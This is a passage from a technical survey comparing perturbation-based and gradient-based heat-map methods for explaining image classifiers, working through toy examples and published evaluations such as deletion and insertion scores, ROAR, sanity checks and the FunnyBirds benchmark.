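Someone with black-box access could approximate the gradient map by brightening one pixel at a time, but this would take 150,529 forward passes. Occlusion makes a large change instead. If it sets a single pixel to zero, the drop in score is

S(x) − S(x with x_i = 0) = x_i · ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂x_i at x with pixel i set to t·x_i) dt

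Ancona and colleagues connect perturbation maps to gradient maps with a formula for how much the classifier's score drops when one pixel is set to black. The drop equals the pixel's value times the average gradient of the score with respect to that pixel as it brightens from black to its actual value, with the rest of the image unchanged.

If the gradient stays constant as x_i goes to zero, the score drops by x_i · ∂S/∂x_i. This product is also used as a heat-map method called gradient × input, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order approximation of setting the input to zero. A mask search that fills with black and starts from the untouched image would compute the same product as its slope at the first step.

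For a score that is linear in the pixels, gradient × input and occlusion agree exactly, and both differ from the plain gradient by the factor x_i. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital from two investments as 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10 whatever the amounts, so an additional dollar adds more to the predicted capital in the second investment. But with 1,000 in the first investment and 10 in the second, removing them one at a time lowers the predicted capital by 1,050 and 100, so the first accounts for more of the present total.

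Deep networks aren't linear, so their perturbation and gradient maps can differ by more than the factor x_i. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to zero would lower the output by 1.

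Gradient × input can also greatly overstate an input's effect. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a neuron that outputs x − 10 when x is above 10 and zero otherwise. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1 and removing the input lowers it by 0.1, but gradient × input gives 10.1. At x = 9.9, both methods give zero.

Removal can also miss an input's effect, because it compares the score at only two values of that input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives the example of periodic functions. If the score is sin(πx) and the input is x = 1, the score is zero both before and after removal, although its slope at the input is −π.

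The faster the gradient can change, the less it can be trusted for larger changes to the image. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that the gradient reveals nothing about these larger changes if the score could be any polynomial of the inputs. For any list of altered images and any yes-or-no answers assigned to them, some polynomial gives those answers while matching the observed score and gradient at the original image.

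The gradient is more informative if it can change only gradually. Suppose the score rises at rate g in some direction, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Moving a distance λ then raises the score by at least

λg − βλ²/2

which is positive only while λ is below 2g/β. With g = 0.1 and β = 1, the guarantee ends at a distance of 0.2. A change as large as hiding a dog's head may lie far outside the guaranteed range.

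### Integrated gradients and the three-region classifier

If each x in the three-region classifier, f = 0.8 · min(1, xA + xB) + 0.1 · xC, can take any value between 0 and 1, a region can be faint as well as present or absent. At the full image, dimming one eye slightly does not change f, so the gradients with respect to xA, xB and xC are 0, 0 and 0.1. Single-region occlusion gave the same three values.

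Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method fades in the whole image from a baseline x′, usually black, and averages each pixel's gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂x_i at x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

With a black baseline, the integrated gradients formula differs from the occlusion formula only in that it brightens all the pixels together, while occlusion brightens one pixel in an otherwise complete image. Implementations approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path from the black image to the original.

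In the three-region classifier, both eyes have strength t at point t, so xA + xB = 2t. Each eye's gradient is 0.8 until t reaches 0.5 and zero after that, so it averages 0.4. The background's gradient is 0.1 throughout.

| Method | What changes | A (one eye) | B (other eye) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One region, very slightly | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Occlusion | One region, completely | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
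| Integrated gradients | All regions together, from absent to fully visible | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Shapley values | Many combinations of regions, completely | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The results depend on the size and number of the changes, as well as on whether a method uses gradients. If a classifier needs to see only one eye, slightly dimming or removing one eye barely changes its score because the other is still visible. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also use images in which both eyes are faint or missing, so they detect what the eyes contribute.

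Integrated gradients match the Shapley values here because the example is symmetric. Both methods assign values that add up to the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline, a property called completeness, and both assign equal values to interchangeable regions. The eyes are interchangeable and together contribute 0.8, so each must get 0.4.

The match disappears if the classifier responds twice as strongly to eye B as to eye A, with f = 0.8 · min(1, xA + 2xB) + 0.1 · xC. Either eye is still enough for the full 0.8, so all eight on-off scores, and therefore the Shapley values, stay the same. But the eyes' contribution now reaches its maximum at t = 1/3, and integrated gradients give eye A 0.27 and eye B 0.53. The difference comes entirely from the classifier's response to partly faded eyes, which removal doesn't measure.

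Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

Choosing a baseline raises the same problem as choosing replacement values. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, a black baseline gives the black pixels of a camera no credit, because the difference between the input and the baseline, x_i − x′_i, is zero. Occlusion with black filling has the same problem.

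Completeness doesn't guarantee that the map mostly reflects the part of the path where the score changes. Where the score is flat, the pixels' contributions must add up to zero, but individual pixels can still get large positive and negative values that cancel. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) studies what these flat stretches contribute for Inception-v3 as a photograph fades in from grey.

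### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Gradient maps of photographs often look speckled. One explanation, which Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, find convincing, is that the derivative fluctuates sharply over very small distances. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image to even out these fluctuations:

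SG(x) = (1/n) · Σ_j ∇S(x + ε_j), with each ε_j drawn from N(0, σ²)

*Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) shows that averaging the gradient over noisy copies changes nothing if the score is linear, because the gradient is the same everywhere. For a curved score, the result depends on the noise level σ. In the three-region classifier, an eye has a nonzero gradient only in copies where the noise brings xA + xB below 1. With σ = 0.15, this happens about once in a million copies, so the eyes still get practically nothing. With σ = 1, and the formula extended to values outside 0 to 1, it happens in 24% of copies. Each eye then gets 0.19, and the background falls to third place.

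Grad-CAM works with feature maps from a late convolutional layer instead of pixels. Its weight for feature map k is the average gradient of the raw class score over the positions on that map:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂S_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

heat map = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k)

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score would rise if the map's activity rose, averaged over the map's positions, and then adds the weighted maps at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because those positions probably belong to other classes. They also found that pixel-level gradient methods give nearly identical maps for different classes, such as the cat and the dog in one photograph, while Grad-CAM separates the two animals.

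Taking gradients at a deeper layer doesn't remove saturation. If each region of the toy classifier had its own feature map, Grad-CAM would give the eyes' maps zero weight and show only the background.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of 0.254. Multiplying Grad-CAM by a fine-grained gradient map raised the correlation to 0.261. Three older methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220. They concluded that Grad-CAM was the most faithful, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, so the Grad-CAM and occlusion maps ranked the parts of a photograph quite differently.

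### When the two families give the same answer

Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad gives the same result, on average, as a version of LIME for continuous inputs. This version, C-LIME, doesn't switch superpixels on and off. It adds normally distributed noise to every input, runs the network on the copies, and fits an unweighted linear regression of the score on the noisy inputs. If both methods use the same noise, with variance σ² for each input, their expected value for input i is

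cov(a_i, f(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the image and f(a) is its score. An analyst can therefore estimate an average gradient without access to any gradients, just by recording which pixels tended to be brighter when the score was higher.

The formula resembles the correlation that Lengerich and colleagues used to rank neurons, but it supports a stronger conclusion. The noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in the others, so if a pixel's value covaries with the score over the whole distribution of copies, the pixel must affect the score.

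SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree when averaged over unlimited perturbed copies. The number of copies that Agarwal and colleagues prove sufficient grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than linearly for C-LIME. In their experiments, around 100 copies were enough for both methods, but the networks had at most 15 inputs. A 224 × 224 RGB image has 150,528, and C-LIME's regression needs at least that many copies to determine a coefficient for each one.

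A higher noise level σ also provably makes both maps more stable. If the gradient never exceeds G, the maps of two images a distance δ apart differ by at most Gδ/(2σ). Doubling σ halves this bound, but the map then describes a wider neighbourhood of the image.

Han and colleagues extended the comparison to eight methods. They treat each one as the search for a linear model that imitates the network on a certain set of altered inputs. The linear model can match either the network's scores or its gradients:

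| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Normal noise added | Scores |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise added | Gradients |
| Gradient | Normal noise added, shrinking to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Whole input scaled by a factor very close to 1 | Gradients |
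| LIME | Random features removed, weighted by LIME's kernel | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | Random features removed, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Scores |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Scores |

Grad-CAM doesn't fit the scheme. C-LIME and SmoothGrad use the same altered inputs and produce the same explanation, even though only SmoothGrad matches gradients. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both match gradients, but they use different inputs and can produce different explanations. As in the toy example, the choice of altered inputs matters more than the use of gradients.

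Han and colleagues use this scheme to derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Even if a linear model imitates the network well on one set of altered inputs, its worst error on some other set is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear model could achieve. The toy classifier's eight on-off images illustrate this. The gradient at the full image corresponds to the formula 0.8 + 0.1 · xC, which gives six of the eight scores exactly but is wrong by 0.8 whenever both eyes are missing. The Shapley formula, 0.4 · xA + 0.4 · xB + 0.1 · xC, is right when both eyes are visible or both are missing, and wrong by 0.4 in the other four cases. No additive formula can keep all eight errors below 0.2.

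Their experiments used tables of health and credit data, not images. They judged each method by altering the features it had ranked lowest and checking how little the prediction changed. When they replaced those features with zeros, the three removal methods did best, along with two gradient methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Part of the reason is that the first five methods all include the factor x_i, at least implicitly, and the other two leave it out.

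Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the network's weights if the network were linear. For continuous inputs, such as pixel values, this favours SmoothGrad and the plain gradient over occlusion. The recommendation makes sense for measuring how the score responds to small changes in brightness, but it's less convincing for finding out whether the classification depends on a dog's head.

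*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) compares methods by how they divide up interactions. Its example is a classifier whose score for "study room" is 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). The book adds 3 on its own, and the three objects add another 2 if all are present. Shapley values divide the 2 equally, so the book gets 3.67. Occlusion assigns the full 2 to each object, so the book gets 5 and the interaction is counted three times.

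Redundant evidence is an interaction with a negative sign. For on-off images, the toy classifier is

f = 0.8 · xA + 0.8 · xB − 0.8 · xA · xB + 0.1 · xC

Occlusion subtracts the full 0.8 from each eye, leaving zero, while Shapley values subtract 0.4 from each. Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should divide each interaction fully among the inputs involved, without counting any of it twice. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet this standard. The proofs require smooth functions, so they use a smooth approximation for networks that set negative responses to zero.

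### Gradients of images with dropped pixels

A method can also remove parts of the image and compute gradients on what remains. *Sampling Matters in Explanations* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2025) sets each pixel to zero with probability p, computes the absolute gradient for the resulting copy, and averages over many copies. In its tests on ResNet50, values of p between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best.

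They designed the method as an alternative to SmoothGrad's noise. When they trained a ResNet50 further on photographs with added noise and altered brightness, its SmoothGrad maps got worse. They attribute this to the network learning to ignore the noise. A map based on small amounts of noise should change if the network's response to noise changes, so the result is not necessarily a failure of SmoothGrad.

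Dropping regions corrects the gradient's error in the toy classifier. With p = 0.7, both eyes are missing from 49% of the copies, and in those copies each eye has a gradient of 0.8. The average gradient for each eye is therefore at least 0.39, compared with 0.1 for the background.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Luo and colleagues compared their method with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on 100 ImageNet photographs, and it scored highest for every network. But they measured success by the mutual information between the image and the map, which is how much can be learned about one from the other. A map that copied the photograph would score extremely well on this measure without revealing anything about the network.

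They also use a plot of ResNet-50's internal features to argue that the altered copies resemble natural images to the network. There is some reason to doubt this, because Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50 often classified photographs with half their patches blacked out as mazes or crosswords. Scattered black pixels may affect a network differently from black squares, but the plot alone doesn't settle the question.

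### Access, resolution and cost

A comparison of methods on natural photographs by You (2026), in *DECAF*, lists the number of passes each one used per image. The table combines those figures with Selvaraju and colleagues' description of Grad-CAM:

| Method | Access needed | Finest detail | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Gradients | One pixel | 1 | 1 |
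| SmoothGrad | Gradients | One pixel | 16 | 16 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | One pixel | 16 | 16 |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients of one layer | One cell of a 14 by 14 grid (VGG-16) | 1 | 1, partial |
| Occlusion | Inputs and outputs | About the size of the square | 49 | 0 |
| RISE | Inputs and outputs | About one cell of the mask grid | 256 | 0 |

These settings make the perturbation methods appear to need less computation than they often do. RISE originally used 8,000 masks for ResNet50, about 31 times the 256 used here, so the sampling error here is about 5.6 times as large. Occlusion with a 35-pixel square and a stride of 7 takes 784 passes instead of 49. Integrated gradients also used only 16 steps, below the range of 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues give. The paper's own method, DECAF, used 18 forward passes, so its author had an interest in showing what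 methods can do with few passes.

The same paper measured time and memory on ImageNet with larger budgets. Integrated gradients with 32 steps took 28.7 milliseconds per image, and RISE with 512 masks took 216.6, so a forward and backward pass took about twice as long as one of RISE's forward passes. At the same rate, RISE would take about 3.4 seconds with 8,000 masks. But peak memory was 50.4 gigabytes for integrated gradients and 14.4 for RISE, presumably because a backward pass requires keeping every layer's activations in memory.

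Gradient-based maps can give a value for every pixel, but they may not be accurate to the pixel. Ancona and colleagues found that these maps vary more from one pixel to the next than occlusion maps do. Some of the extra detail may be real, but some of it is fluctuation that SmoothGrad averages away. Grad-CAM avoids this fluctuation by using a coarse grid whose cells each cover 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image.

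Access to a network's internals also affects what a map can depend on. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical explanations, even if they compute those outputs differently. Black-box methods meet this condition automatically, apart from random variation, because they use only outputs. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also meet it, since derivatives depend only on how the output varies with the input. Grad-CAM can violate it because its map depends on the features that one layer computes.

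## How the maps are tested, and what the scores show

When two heat maps of the same photograph highlight different regions, researchers can't check them against a correct map, because they don't know what the network relied on. Instead, they test maps indirectly, for example by removing the pixels a map ranks highest, comparing the map with boxes that people drew, or randomizing the network's weights and checking whether the map changes. These tests measure different things, and a method that scores well on one often scores poorly on another.

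### Deletion and insertion

For the deletion score, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to zero from highest-ranked to lowest, a fixed number at a time, and record the class probability after each step until the whole image is zero. For the insertion score, they start from a heavily blurred copy and restore the original pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve.

The insertion test starts from a blurred canvas to avoid hard edges. On a plain canvas, the outline of the visible area can look like an object, and the network might classify an oval patch as a balloon. Blurring also gave every method a higher insertion score. The deletion test uses a plain fill because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred area contains from its surroundings and from the coarse detail that survives.

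Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. In the three-region classifier, f = 0.8 · min(1, xA + xB) + 0.1 · xC, the two eyes are interchangeable, which leaves three orders to compare. With clean removal in both tests, the scores are:

| Order | Insertion score (high is good) | Deletion score (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Eye, eye, background | 0.683 | 0.483 |
| Eye, background, eye | 0.717 | 0.717 |
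| Background, eye, eye | 0.483 | 0.683 |

The occlusion map, which ranks the background first, scores poorly on both tests because they remove regions cumulatively and eventually remove both eyes. But the ranking with the best insertion score has the worst deletion score, because showing one eye is enough to raise the class score, while lowering it requires removing both. When evidence is redundant, there may be no ranking that scores best on both tests.

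### The 2018 results

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on ImageNet's validation photographs:

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

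RISE has the best result in every column, though its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG16 is only slightly larger than the variation between its runs. It also used far more computation. For ResNet50, RISE used 8,000 masked copies of each image, LIME used 1,000, and occlusion used 441, made by moving a 64-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, yet it beat occlusion in all four columns. The table therefore doesn't show that perturbation maps as a group are better than gradient maps.

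Insertion scores are better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but deletion scores are worse for all four methods. The paper says that the values are better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier, which fits only the insertion scores. A more confident network probably raises the whole curve, which helps insertion and hurts deletion. The scores can be used to rank maps of the same network, but not to tell which network is easier to explain.

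Scores from different papers are hard to compare too. Novello and colleagues reported an insertion score of 0.554 for RISE on ResNet50, compared with 0.727 here. The choice of blur, the number of pixels per step and the sample of photographs can all change the score.

### The pointing game

The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel of a map. If it falls inside the box that a person drew around the object, it counts as a hit, and the accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over the object categories. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, and took the other methods' results from an earlier paper:

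| Method | VGG16, VOC | VGG16, COCO | ResNet50, VOC | ResNet50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 87.3% | 50.7% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| c-MWP | 80.0% | 49.6% | 89.2% | 57.4% |
| CAM | – | – | 90.6% | 58.4% |

CAM (class activation mapping) is the forerunner of Grad-CAM. It takes a weighted sum of the last feature maps, using the classifier's weights for the class, so it works only on certain architectures, which don't include VGG16. The other method, c-MWP, traces a class back through the layers by a probabilistic competition between neurons. Both need access to the network's internals.

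RISE won clearly on VGG16 with VOC, but CAM beat it on ResNet50 with both collections. On ResNet50, CAM and Grad-CAM weight the feature maps in the same proportions, so they give practically the same map. This kind of map therefore lost to RISE on deletion and insertion and won when the standard was a box drawn by a person. (The comparison is loose, because the ResNet50 networks in the two experiments had different training.)

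The pointing game can show that a map locates objects, but this is evidence that the map is faithful to the network only if the network relies on those objects. The test is also lenient because a map needs only one pixel in the right place. A map that always marked the centre of the picture, regardless of the network, would get many hits because people tend to centre objects in photographs.

### Search methods and the 2026 results

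By July 2026, methods that search for an ordering of regions had much better deletion and insertion scores than RISE. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* reports these results for photographs that ResNet-101 classified correctly, each divided into 64 superpixels:

| Method | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 |
| IGOS++ | 0.484 | 0.356 |
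| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| HSIC | 0.625 | 0.227 |
| PhaseWin | 0.804 | 0.148 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 |

IGOS++ optimises a mask with the help of integrated gradients. The comparison has no results for Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion on this network, so the plain gradient, the simplest gradient method, has to represent the whole gradient family. Search beats RISE and the plain gradient by a wide margin on these measures, but the comparison can't show by how much search would beat Grad-CAM.

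The paper treats insertion as the main measure for correctly classified photographs, and TRACE improves greedy search's insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848. But it worsens the deletion score, from 0.130 to 0.142. The same happens with a version of the network from CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions, where insertion rises from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion from 0.046 to 0.072.

The three-region classifier shows a possible reason. The score TRACE uses to choose its starting set ranks an eye and the background as the best pair, whereas greedy search's usual rating ranks the two eyes highest. Starting with an eye and the background improves insertion, but during deletion the other eye remains as a substitute. Results on the CLIP network are consistent with this. When TRACE chose 20 regions instead of 8, leaving fewer substitutes outside the set, its deletion score improved from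 0.072 to 0.058 and its insertion score hardly changed.

A larger problem is that these methods optimize what the test measures. Greedy search selects regions by the class scores of masked images, and the insertion test masks the image in the same way and measures the same score. The paper's appendix describes ordered search as a method that "directly optimizes the object that insertion and deletion replay". RISE also uses masked images, but it averages over random masks and doesn't search for an ordering that raises the score quickly.

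The high insertion score therefore shows only that greedy search found an order of regions that raises this network's score quickly with this fill. It doesn't establish that the network relied on those regions in the intact photograph, and the results give some reason to doubt that it did. An insertion curve ends with the complete photograph, so its highest point can't be lower than the score for that photograph. For the plain gradient, the highest point averages 0.807, so the complete photographs average at most 0.807. The curves from greedy search average 0.841 over their whole length, including the early steps with only a few regions visible, so the partial images score higher on average than the complete photographs.

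The network's confidence was thus higher for the partial images than for the original photographs. Higher confidence raises the insertion score whether it comes from a search leaving out regions that count against the class, which is legitimate, or from missingness bias, and both may have contributed here.

The circularity also affects simpler methods, though less. RISE and the deletion test both black out removed areas, which might favour RISE over a method that uses another fill. But RISE also scored best on the insertion test in 2018, which started from a blurred image, so the shared black fill can't explain its whole lead.

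### Retraining after removal

A network's score may fall during deletion because the evidence is gone or because the image has become strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes by training new networks on the altered images. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every training image and every test image.
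2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Train five networks for each share and average the results. The shares were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

The new network was trained on images with such gaps, so the gaps themselves should no longer disrupt its predictions. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the map has marked pixels whose information is hard to replace.

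In a control test, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced. After retraining, the network reached 63.53% with the same share of pixels replaced. Most of the accuracy loss in the ordinary deletion test, at least for scattered pixels, therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

Hooker and colleagues then compared maps with this random control. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass) all did worse than random on ImageNet, a food dataset and a bird dataset. They also did no better than a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

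None of the 18 methods in the study was a perturbation method. Hooker and colleagues say they chose methods that had available code and clear instructions and were easy to apply to ResNet-50. The amount of computation would also have been a serious obstacle. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, so computing RISE maps with 8,000 masks would take about 10 billion forward passes before any retraining began.

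Later studies did include perturbation methods, on a smaller scale. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, whose images are very small. Two gradient methods, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did badly, as accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM, another gradient method, did best, with the paper's own method, InputIBA, slightly behind.

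The two leaders both produce smooth maps. To test whether this mattered, the same paper smoothed the InputIBA maps, and their results rose to the level of the other two. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. This makes sense for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels carry similar information. A speckled map removes scattered pixels, whose content a retrained network can recover from the pixels in between, while a smooth map removes a solid area and leaves nothing nearby to recover it from.

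Smoothness can't explain why random pixels beat the gradient maps, since random pixels are as scattered as possible. The reason may be that gradient maps often follow edges. Replacing those pixels with a flat colour may trace the object's outline, and a network trained on such images could learn to classify them by that outline. Balasubramanian and Feizi's warning that a mask's shape can reveal the class would then apply to ROAR too.

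ROAD (remove and debias) is a successor that needs less computation because it avoids retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder to see, and then tests the original network. Since only the test images need maps, ROAD is far more practical for RISE or LIME. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD too.

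### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data. Each example has 16 features and a label that depends on a hidden number z. Four features contain a faint trace of z, and all 16 share a much stronger noise signal. The researchers fitted a linear model and then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carry no trace of z. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would for a good order, but with retraining it stayed level until those 12 features, or 75% of the total, were gone.

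"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" concludes that the test without retraining gave the wrong answer, but that test correctly showed that the original model uses the 12 features. These features share noise with the other four, so a least-squares model gives them weights that subtract it. Removing them takes that correction away from the original model, whereas a retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using the four features alone. ROAR therefore correctly showed that the 12 features aren't needed to predict the target from the data.

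ROAR alone therefore can't show what a particular network relies on. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the maps. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same point, calling ROAR more an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

*GANMEX* studies explanations of why a classifier chose one class over another, using a generative network to supply the comparison image. For its version of ROAR, it trained a separate classifier for each pair of classes. Occlusion with generated fills had the best result overall, and occlusion with fills of zero did worse. This supports perturbation, but it is as much evidence for using generated fills as for using occlusion.

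Redundancy also complicates this test. If two regions carry the same information, a retrained network can use whichever remains, so its accuracy may not fall until both are gone. Hooker and colleagues therefore measure accuracy at several levels of removal, and expect a sudden drop when the last region carrying that information is removed.

### Scrambling the network

A heat map that explains a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new map with the original after each layer. In a variant, they randomised only one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network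 until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed when every weight was random. Such a map can't help find a fault in a network, since it would look the same without the fault.

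Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. In their maps of a junco photograph, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. Rank correlations that ignored the sign of each pixel's value stayed high, but those that included the sign fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, also produces convincing maps, so looking at a map is a poor way to judge it.

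In their main results, Adebayo and colleagues discuss only gradient-based methods. Black-box perturbation methods would probably pass the weight test too. RISE builds its map from the network's scores, and a network with random weights is likely to score all the masked copies similarly, so the map would be mostly sampling noise. A LIME map would still show the outlines of its superpixels, since those come from the image, but the ranking of the superpixels should change.

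These tests can rule a method out, but passing them is only weak evidence that it marks the right pixels. A program that drew a new random map every time would pass both tests, because its maps would never resemble one another.

### Synthetic birds with removable parts

Researchers who generate their own images can remove a bird's beak without leaving a hole. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does this with 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented species. Each species is a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail, with each part chosen from a small set of designs. To remove a part, the researchers render the same scene again without it. The training images include incomplete birds, labelled with every species that fits the remaining parts, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on.

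RISE still paints black areas over the birds to make its map, but the test removes whole parts of the birds and leaves a natural-looking image. The test therefore no longer perturbs images the way the method does.

To grade a map, Hesse and colleagues first add up its values within each part. One of their tests, single deletion, compares these totals with the drop in the raw class score when each part is removed:

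SD = 1/2 + (1/2N) · Σ_n ρ_n

where ρ_n is the rank correlation for image n and N is the number of images. A perfect ranking gets 1, a reversed one gets 0, and guessing gets about 0.5. Other tests check whether the parts a map marks are enough to keep the prediction, whether removing them changes it, whether the map also marks irrelevant parts, and whether it moves to the appropriate parts when the target species changes.

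Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of networks and methods. The methods included RISE, LIME, integrated gradients, gradient × input and Grad-CAM, each tested on VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Averaged over the networks, integrated gradients did best of these five. LIME was about as good at finding the relevant parts, but its coefficients were poor at showing how much each part mattered. RISE and Grad-CAM tended to miss parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. The order of the methods changed with the network. For example, RISE and gradient × input swapped places. Every method was weak at ranking the parts by importance.

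Integrated gradients did worse than a random choice of pixels in ROAR but best of five widely used methods on the synthetic birds. Much of this difference may come from the size of the region each test measures. ROAR removes individual pixels, so speckled maps score poorly, while the bird tests add up the values over a whole wing or tail, which averages out much of the speckle. An analyst could therefore reasonably use a map to find which part of an object matters, even if the map is useless for choosing individual pixels.

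The answers in this dataset are less certain than its design suggests, because researchers know which parts define a species but must estimate which parts a trained network uses. Single deletion estimates this by removing one part at a time, so it has the same weakness as occlusion and would rank the background first in the three-region classifier.

The birds' parts are also often redundant. The 50 species are a random sample from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so a bird missing its tail matches a second species only about 15% of the time, and a bird missing any other single part does so less often. A network that had learned the rules perfectly would usually be just as sure of the species with one part missing. The test can still rank the parts because it uses the raw score, which may fall without changing the decision. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified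 model that treats each part separately.

### When the test matches the method

You compared perturbation and gradient methods on these birds and on ImageNet photographs, using the same kind of measure for both. For ImageNet, he divided each photograph into 16 patches, removed them one at a time and compared the drops with each method's ranking. The figures are rank correlations, averaged over ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a vision transformer:

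| Method | FunnyBirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, 512 masks | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| KernelSHAP, 512 masks | 0.299 | 0.447 |
| Integrated gradients, 32 steps | 0.271 | 0.242 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |
| Removing one part or patch, ignoring the sign | 0.324 | 0.371 |
| DECAF, nine stages | 0.406 | 0.379 |

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference image back through the layers. DECAF, You's own method, compares copies of the image with and without each part while gradually revealing both.

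RISE ranks above integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on the bird collection but below both on the photographs, and the two gradient methods also swap places. RISE used only 512 masks, which made its maps noisy, but it used the same number in both tests, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

KernelSHAP shows the circularity most clearly. On ImageNet, where it removes patches in the same way as the test, it leads with 0.447. On the birds, where the test removes parts by a different procedure, it falls to 0.299, level with RISE. You lists it separately because it has information about the test that the other general methods lack. The search methods on ResNet-101 had a similar advantage, and nobody has yet reported how much of their lead would remain if the test used a different fill or redrew the image.

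## What a single heat map leaves out

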